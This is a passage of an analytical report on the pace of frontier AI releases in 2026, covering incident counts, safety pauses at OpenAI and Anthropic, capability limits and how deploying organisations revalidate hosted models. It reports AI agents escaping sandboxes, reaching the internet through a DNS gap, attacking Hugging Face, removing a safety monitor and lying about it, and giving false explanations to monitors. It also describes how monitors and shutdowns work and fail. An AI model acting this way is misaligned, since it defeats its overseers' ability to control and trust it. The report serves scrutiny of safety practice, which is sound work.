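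This partly supports OpenAI's argument that developers learn from releasing models. But users can report only what they can see, and a fast correction does not undo all the harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers, but it could not reverse any decisions people had made that weekend on the faulty version's advice. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of its private code.

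These cases are a poor guide to how often short testing causes harm, since they are famous because something went wrong. A model that a company tests for three days and releases without trouble attracts no attention, and neither does a fault that testers find in the third week and fix before launch. The cases do show that extra time achieves little if nobody acts on what the testers report, or if the test itself isn't safe to run.

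### What incident counts can show

Counts of AI incidents are rising, and they avoid the problem of choosing a few famous cases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a peak of 435 in January 2026. Companies were releasing models frequently over the same period, but that overlap doesn't establish that the releases caused the rise.

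The totals depend partly on how each project collects its cases. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database. This makes its records more reliable but favours English-language news and prominent events. The OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically in many languages, so its numbers are much higher. Its records also reflect news coverage more than the events themselves. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the break-ins it describes took place between April and July.

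A count can rise even if AI products have not become any more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

If AI use grows by 30% in a year and the share of incidents recorded grows by 20%, the count rises by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) even when the incident rate stays the same. That is almost exactly the increase from 233 to 362. These growth rates are invented for illustration, but use and recording have both grown. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations now use AI, and TIME attributes part of the rise in incidents to greater media attention.

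More recent figures have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 108 added between November 2025 and January 2026. But many of the 148 happened long before May, and at least 15 involve Kosovo, because Atherton searched for older cases there. Those 15 equal more than a third of the difference between the two periods. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years also change as editors add old cases.

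Most of the new entries have little to do with how long anyone tested a frontier model. Scams and impersonation make up the largest group, with 27 incidents, followed by political and other influence operations, with 25. Another 18 involve robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems. Only 11 fall under AI agents and cybersecurity. Some of the scams may use new models, but a criminal can also fake a voice or a photograph with tools that have been available for years.

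The database also gives every incident the same weight. One of the 148 entries is about scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand money for a vet, and an attack by 700 agents on a major technology company would also count as one entry.

To find out whether faster releases cause more incidents, researchers would need to know which model version was involved in each incident, how widely it was being used and how long testers had access to it before release. They could then compare incident rates for models with short and long testing periods. They would still have to account for capability, because a stronger model can do more damage even after the same amount of testing.

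## What developers gained by delaying models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or paused training for safety reasons, which provides some evidence of what extra time can achieve. One of the shortest delays had the clearest results. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September and used the time to find and fix several ways for them to escape onto the internet. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay is ongoing and has no results yet.

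| What the company held back | Period | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general access to Claude Mythos Preview | until wider successors in June 2026 | time for selected partners to repair flaws, with an unclear benefit |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks, announced on 18 August | stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | the same |
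| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | repairs to previously unknown weaknesses |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved in late September | no public exposure to a model that did worse on safety tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | none yet |

### A head start for defenders

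In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. It released successors more widely in June. The case for restricting such a model is that security teams can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get a similar model.

The benefit of the head start depends on how many repairs reach users in time. Suppose the partners find 1,000 flaws and repair 60% of them before the wider release, and 70% of users install each repair. The average user is then protected from 420 of the flaws (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7) and still exposed to 580. Counting only the flaws discovered would make the head start look more than twice as useful as it was.

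Fixes can take a long time to reach users. In the autumn, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, but users had no new version to install. Nobody had realised that the bug was a security problem.

The effect of Mythos Preview on policy is easier to see. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited it as proof that AI models now matter for national security. Anthropic had until then mainly supported transparency laws, but Amodei now called for compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release. However, he changed his position because of the model's abilities, which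 would have been just as alarming without the restricted release. The best evidence for the restriction would be the number of serious flaws it had protected users from by June.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July, after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities, and it paused parts of that work too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

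On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said capabilities had started to improve much faster, and that OpenAI had promised to step in if they outpaced its safety work. Some lower-risk training of Astra had resumed by then, but Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

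OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company began releasing it that week.

During the pause, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions, and removed shared services that agents might exploit. It also extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring increases the computing power needed for that work by an estimated 20%. With a fixed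 supply of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about 17% less of it (1 − 1/1.2), and this reduction continues after the pause.

OpenAI's best evidence of improvement is a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, did so in 48% of cases. Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

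The difference is large, but the pause may not have caused it. Astra is a different model, and OpenAI designed the test after studying the failure it wanted to prevent. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If OpenAI ran 100 cases, for example, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97^100). In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

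### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an internal model on a task that involved identifying a person mentioned in a blog. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used that gap to consult an outside chatbot. The chatbot did not identify the person and asked for more information.

The August changes made detection much faster than in July, when OpenAI took eight days to discover the attack on Hugging Face. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed and staff were confused about what had happened. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts allows only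 30 minutes.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Researchers gave the agents code and hints. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet, and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. To do this, they exploited badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including the flaw in Brotli, which could let an attacker run code on other people's computers.

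OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It gave the date and duration in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause*. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is fairly modest because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

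Outsiders can confirm part of the result. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and released new versions, which protects many people who have never used ChatGPT. Most of the other repairs are internal, and OpenAI itself judged them sufficient. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

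At the rate used earlier, 15 index points a year, 11 days of progress comes to about 0.45 points (15 × 11/365). OpenAI's actual loss may have been larger or smaller, but this is little to give up for closing several escape routes. The company could have run the same exercise before the models escaped in July, because it required nothing learned from releasing a model.

### The Astra successor that stayed inside

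OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, just before its annual developer conference, it shelved the model because it had done worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If the report is right, bad safety test results can still stop a launch at OpenAI, even at a commercially awkward moment.

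The gain from shelving the model is hard to measure because nobody knows what the public would have experienced with it. The delay also did little to slow OpenAI's research. In November the company published a chart of its pretraining progress that included GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Shelving a release protects users from that model, but it does not by itself give safety researchers more time before the next one.

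### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay comes much earlier in development. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait until January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then.

Anthropic wants to make its model's weights harder to steal and the model's behaviour more reliable. It is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. It also wants to check that it can supervise the result of a new training technique before adopting it. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work and is now moving more than 100 others.

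Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is a mocking commentary, but its details of the training delay match the Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

If Anthropic's models are improving by about 26 points a year, as METR's study implies, a six-week delay sets them back by at most about three points. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. In September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to work on alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays.

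Anthropic could show in January whether the delay had worked. For example, it could hire the same experts to try to steal the weights before and after the changes, and publish how far they got each time. The number of employees it has moved shows that it is spending money on security, but not whether the weights are harder to steal.

### A wait before the model helps build the next one

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety research once the company considers it safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend.

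The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. To see its effect, suppose the next model would take W days to build with the help of the current one, and a newly trained model lets the company work g times as fast. If the company must wait w days before using the new model, and w is less than W, the next one takes

days to next model = w + (W − w)/g

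The table shows the results for W = 180. All the numbers are invented.

| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 10 times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

If a new model speeds up research moderately, a 14-day wait adds only five days to the development of the next one. A 90-day wait makes the next model take more than five times as long as it otherwise would if the new model makes research ten times as fast. However much models speed up research, no generation can take less time than the wait. This limits how quickly models can follow one another, which supports Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

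The wait also gives people time to study the new model. A 14-day wait includes ten working days, half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, while a 60-day wait includes more than 40.

A company could get around the rule in several ways. It might release a series of models after deciding that each one isn't good enough to count as an advance. It might use a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training. Some safety research also improves capabilities, since a model learns to do a task properly when its training environment is harder to cheat in.

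Checking compliance would require records of which models employees and AI agents used, when, and for what. Embedded evaluators could compare these records with the date training ended, but customers and rival companies could not.

### Pachocki's limit on capability

In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should agree not to train models past a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor them. He suggested measuring that level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

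A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the actual next token, its error on that token is −ln(p). The average error over a large body of text is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability, e^(−loss), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

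| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet identify |

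Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki admitted nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. This is an argument for stopping before the next level instead of waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous ability.

Under Pachocki's plan, the industry would set a first limit and a milestone that developers must reach before passing it. His example is a successor to current monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But he named neither the first limit nor a date for it, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit.

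A limit of this kind would stop progress in pretraining regardless of its cause, whereas a waiting period slows only the progress that comes from using new models in research. METR thinks AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but OpenAI attributes its own mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. If both are right, the same waiting period would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

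Perplexity's biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have very similar scores, because OpenAI made most of its progress between them in post-training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and wants the limits to use other measurements too.

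Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one company's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, the models' losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would give both models a score of 0.2, but a model trained on more text like the passage would still have an advantage.

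An outside body could address much of this by testing every company's pretrained model on a secret collection of new text. The text would have to stay secret so that a model couldn't train on it and score better without becoming more capable in general. Outsiders currently cannot check even OpenAI's figures, which come from private code.

OpenAI's leaders have endorsed the idea. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. They also wanted companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that their plan is less detailed than Amodei's and gives the government no role. Amodei wants the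 law to block the training or use of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Without enforcement, companies would be tempted to break a shared limit, as in the race models. No other developer had publicly agreed to OpenAI's limits when Pachocki proposed them.

### Doubts among the staff

Some of the pressure for these measures came from employees. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 people at the main AI companies signed a letter asking for a mechanism to moderate the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). The concern therefore extended well beyond a few safety researchers.

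By November, some employees doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models at all. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, Daily Sabah reported on 24 November. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, others wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and still others wanted to stop training new ones.

These people worried mainly that reinforcement learning may teach a very capable model to cheat on tests and get around its restrictions, and that the most advanced models were hiding more of their reasoning. Some models reportedly gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the companies are losing one of their main ways to notice bad behaviour just as models become better at it. This is why Pachocki wants a replacement for current monitors before developers go further.

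The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show what most employees think. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed their concerns in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow or hold back releases even when this was costly, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The evidence supports Anthropic's point well, because the break-ins by both companies' models happened during testing, and OpenAI's September pause was also a response to an internal model. People who fear escape more than misuse therefore have good reason to want a pause in training, or at least much tighter limits on internal use.

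### Was there really a delay?

Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic ever planned to start pretraining in November. Big technical projects often run late, and a company that was going to miss its date anyway could describe the delay as a safety decision. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei has admitted a related problem with Anthropic's risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

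OpenAI had another possible reason to slow down in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in the same week that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. The shortage doesn't explain the pause later that month, which followed a specific incident and produced repairs, but it shows why a company's stated reason for slowing down needs checking.

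Companies could make future delays easier to believe by giving evaluators a dated training schedule in advance. The evaluators could then confirm a change of plan without publishing the schedule. They could also check what the company did instead, because much of its other research can continue while one large training run is delayed. Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, and OpenAI kept training smaller models in August. Both companies need some experiments to improve safety, but the same experiments may help them train the delayed model faster once that training starts.

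Critics have also called Amodei's proposals marketing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the theory that the September essay was meant to attract attention before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That sale took place on 19 November, 11 days before Anthropic announced the training delay, so the delay could not have raised the sale price. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Although a share price can move for many reasons in one day, the delay evidently did not frighten investors, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was sacrificing its commercial interests.

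### Rivals, China and Washington

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of any lead Anthropic has. This is why both he and Altman want rules that apply to everyone.

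President Trump has argued against strict regulation because China might catch up. Amodei estimates that the best American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. The US could therefore delay once and stay ahead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well.

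Amodei wants the United States to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protecting American models from theft and copying, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz agrees that America has room to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also hopes for an international agreement, but export controls give China a reason to distrust one. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

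Smaller companies have a different complaint. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the largest developers would write rules only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut down a model. Amodei's June proposal partly addresses both points. Its tests would apply only to models trained with computing power above a certain threshold, which would exempt most small companies, and it called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would still have to pay for testing and delays without Anthropic's revenue.

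Others think the proposals are too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a full stop as impractical and undesirable, because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian governments to build it first.

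Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose sales if they trained fewer models. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections make new federal rules more likely to reach a vote, but Trump could still veto them. Until a law passes, each company decides how long to delay its own models, and it would lose money by delaying them longer.

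## What frequent model changes demand of organisations that use them

An organisation that builds on a hosted model has to repeat some of its testing whenever the supplier replaces that model. It can usually skip most releases, because suppliers tend to keep each stable version running for a year or more. Problems arise when the organisation's checks take longer than the supplier's notice period, or when the model's behaviour changes without a change of name.

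A hypothetical bank uses a hosted model to handle customers' complaints. The model rates the urgency of each complaint from 1 to 10 and drafts a reply, and the bank's software sends every complaint rated 7 or higher to a specialist.

### Notice of retirement

The bank has to know when its current model will stop working. The table compares the retirement rules of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its cloud service. Anthropic's rules come from *Model deprecations*, and Google's come from *Gemini deprecations*, which Google last updated in June 2026.

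| Supplier | Notice for a stable model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | at least 6 months, or 3 for specialised versions | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | at least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | date normally set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | one version of GPT-4o: retired on 31 March 2026 |
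| Google | no stated minimum | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released on 17 June 2025, shutdown no earlier than 16 October 2026 |

The bank can't fully rely on these notice periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its rules allow a faster schedule for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for this one.

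The retirement date also depends on where the bank buys the model. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. It automatically moved customers of its regional service to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that service. A bank that had to keep its data in one region therefore could not have tested the replacement there first. Customers could turn off automatic upgrades, but their software would then stop working on retirement day.

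Preview models can disappear much sooner. Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview after 111 days. In June 2026 Google was recommending another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the replacement for the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Microsoft advise customers against using their previews for important work. A bank that applied the same caution to Google's previews would have had to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with a different kind of model.

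### From the system card to a fallback

Once the bank has chosen a replacement, it reads the system card, if there is one yet. A bank moving from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant would have found mixed results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The new model made fewer factual errors, especially on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It resisted 99% of known prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads), about the same as the old model. Prompt injections matter to a bank that uses the model to read complaints, because customers can write anything in them.

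However, the new model did worse on a jailbreak test, a result OpenAI considers preliminary. The share of acceptable answers to difficult prompts fell from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content. OpenAI measured these shares without the extra filters it adds in production, so the bank has to find out which filters cover its own connection and add any it lacks.

A system card cannot show whether the new model will still rate a complaint about a frozen account as urgent, so the hypothetical bank needs its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a deployer write down in advance what the model must do, group its tests by type of risk, and block an update if any group fails. The bank might require that 99% of urgent complaints reach a specialist and that its software can read every answer. If it looked only at an average score, better-written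 replies could hide a rise in missed urgent complaints.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, while output for tasks that required a strict format changed more. The trial was small and partly manual, but it tested format consistency, which the bank needs because its software cannot route a complaint if the rating arrives in the wrong format.

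Prompts that suit one model may not suit the next. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a search company, Tursio, whose prompts were stable on an older version of GPT-4. The same prompts passed 98% of the company's tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5. If the invented bank handled 10,000 complaints a week, a 2% failure rate would mean 200 mishandled complaints every week until it adjusted its prompts.

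The bank may also have to change its code. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, so a bank that had lowered it to get more consistent ratings would get an error. A bank that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on complaints it had received would have a bigger problem, because OpenAI will shut down the fine-tuned version together with the original. Eight days before the shutdown, OpenAI will also stop letting customers fine-tune a replacement through its self-service platform.

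After the responsible managers approve the new model, the bank can give it a small share of complaints, compare its ratings with the old model's, and then switch fully. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring and a few "canary" cases chosen to reveal a change in the model's usual behaviour. The bank can fall back on the old model until the supplier retires it. After that, the bank needs either another model it has already tested or enough staff to read the complaints.

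### Ten weeks of checks, seven weeks between models

Suppose that all this takes the bank ten weeks and that its supplier replaces the model every seven weeks, removing the old version immediately. The bank finishes validating version 1 in week 10, when version 2 has been in use for three weeks. A second team could start on version 2 in week 7, but it would finish in week 17, three weeks after version 3 arrived. With enough teams, the bank could validate every version, but it would finish each validation after the version had been removed, so the model in use would always be unvalidated.

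If the supplier allows it, a customer can solve this problem by pinning a version, which means continuing to use it while the supplier releases newer ones. If each version stays available for 52 weeks, the bank can validate version 1 by week 10 and use it until week 52. In week 42 it starts validating version 7, which has just come out, and it switches in week 52. Each validation gives the bank 42 weeks of use, and it skips five versions each time.

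The bank could instead test only what has changed. If this takes four weeks and the supplier removes the old version immediately, it helps only a little, because the bank still uses an unchecked model for four weeks out of seven. It works well if the old version remains available for those four weeks.

| Old version stays available | Bank's check | Time on a checked version | Time the team spends checking |
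|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | full, 10 weeks | none | all |
| not at all | changes only, 4 weeks | 3 weeks in 7 | 4 weeks in 7 |
| 4 weeks after its replacement arrives | changes only, 4 weeks | all | 4 weeks in 7 |
| until 52 weeks after launch | full, 10 weeks | all, after the first validation | 10 weeks in 42 |

Pinning a model for a year takes 24% of the team's time, compared with 57% for checking the changes in every release, and it allows more thorough checks. However, the bank uses an older model. If the supplier's models improve by 15 index points a year, the bank's model is about 14 points behind the newest one just before it switches.

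The seven-week interval is close to real practice. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between 5 February and 22 September 2026, or about one every eight weeks. But it does not plan to retire any of them until at least a year after launch, so a bank using them could follow the last row of the table. The bank would have to plan from the earliest possible retirement date rather than wait for Anthropic's formal notice, because the 60-day notice period is ten days shorter than the bank's validation.

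Microsoft names a model's replacement only 90 to 120 days before the model retires, which makes early planning harder. It says models improve so quickly that a replacement chosen earlier might no longer be the best one. Ninety days is nearly 13 weeks, so the invented bank would still have time. But customers who reserve computing capacity in a particular region may get only about 30 days to test the replacement there.

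Testing only the changes also requires the bank to know what has changed, and the supplier's release notes won't cover every effect on complaints. To find the others, the bank could have each new version rate a fixed set of old complaints. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested a similar check on models that grade essays. Having the models regrade the same 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts in scoring. If the bank's check were equally good and each of six releases brought one shift, it would have only about a 26% chance of catching all six (0.8^6). Five shifts are too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows why the bank should still do a full validation from time to time.

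### How much behaviour changes between versions

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chishti and colleagues recount that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Random variation was much smaller. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), answers from the same version disagreed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of the repeated tests that Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported.

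Recent models can change just as sharply. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, the study closest to the invented bank's use, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On a main sample of 24 papers, with a few excluded for some models, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the newer Opus version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than the older one's.

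When Guo ran both versions again, each changed its verdict on only one paper, so chance cannot explain the difference. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help either. Opus 4.6 favoured 92% and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%.

In a comparison that removed the wording of praise and blame, the newer Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another AI model checked these points on 30 papers and found that the text supported most of them, 83% for Opus 5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.6. The two versions also ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. A bank facing such a shift could keep much of the ranking and use past complaints that its specialists had already judged to set a new threshold.

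A new threshold cannot correct for every model change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), updating a small Mistral model replaced 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. If an update made the bank's model rate nearly every complaint 6, no threshold could separate the urgent complaints from the rest.

Guo is one independent researcher, and reviewing papers is a different task from rating complaints. The OpenAI models in the study also changed much less, with acceptance rates between 0% and 29% in every generation. So a new version does not always bring a large shift, but the bank cannot know whether the next one will.

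An update can also make many individual answers worse while the average improves. Suppose that the old model handles 80 of 100 complaints correctly. The new one gets 8 of those 80 wrong but handles 13 of the other 20 correctly, for a total of 85. The score rises by five points, and 21 customers get a different result. Researchers call the eight new errors negative flips, and the negative flip rate is

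negative flip rate = old successes that now fail / all old successes

or 10% in this case (8/80).

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to predict negative flips in small open models. They tested measures such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how much its predictions differed from the old model's. The best measure depended on the task and the update. When a measure works, a deployer can send risky cases back to the old model, but the bank could not do this once the supplier had retired that model. Users of hosted models also can't see most of the internal data these measures need.

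Such regressions may become less common as a line of models matures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of six model families used to judge whether search results are relevant. All six showed substantial changes, but in one family the regressions gradually declined as the developer made smaller refinements.

### Changes behind the same name

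Pinning a version does not guarantee its behaviour will stay the same. Some names refer to whichever version the supplier currently prefers, so the model behind the name can change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 in long conversations with users, both run through OpenAI's API. In August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. Different teams ran the tests, which may explain part of the difference.

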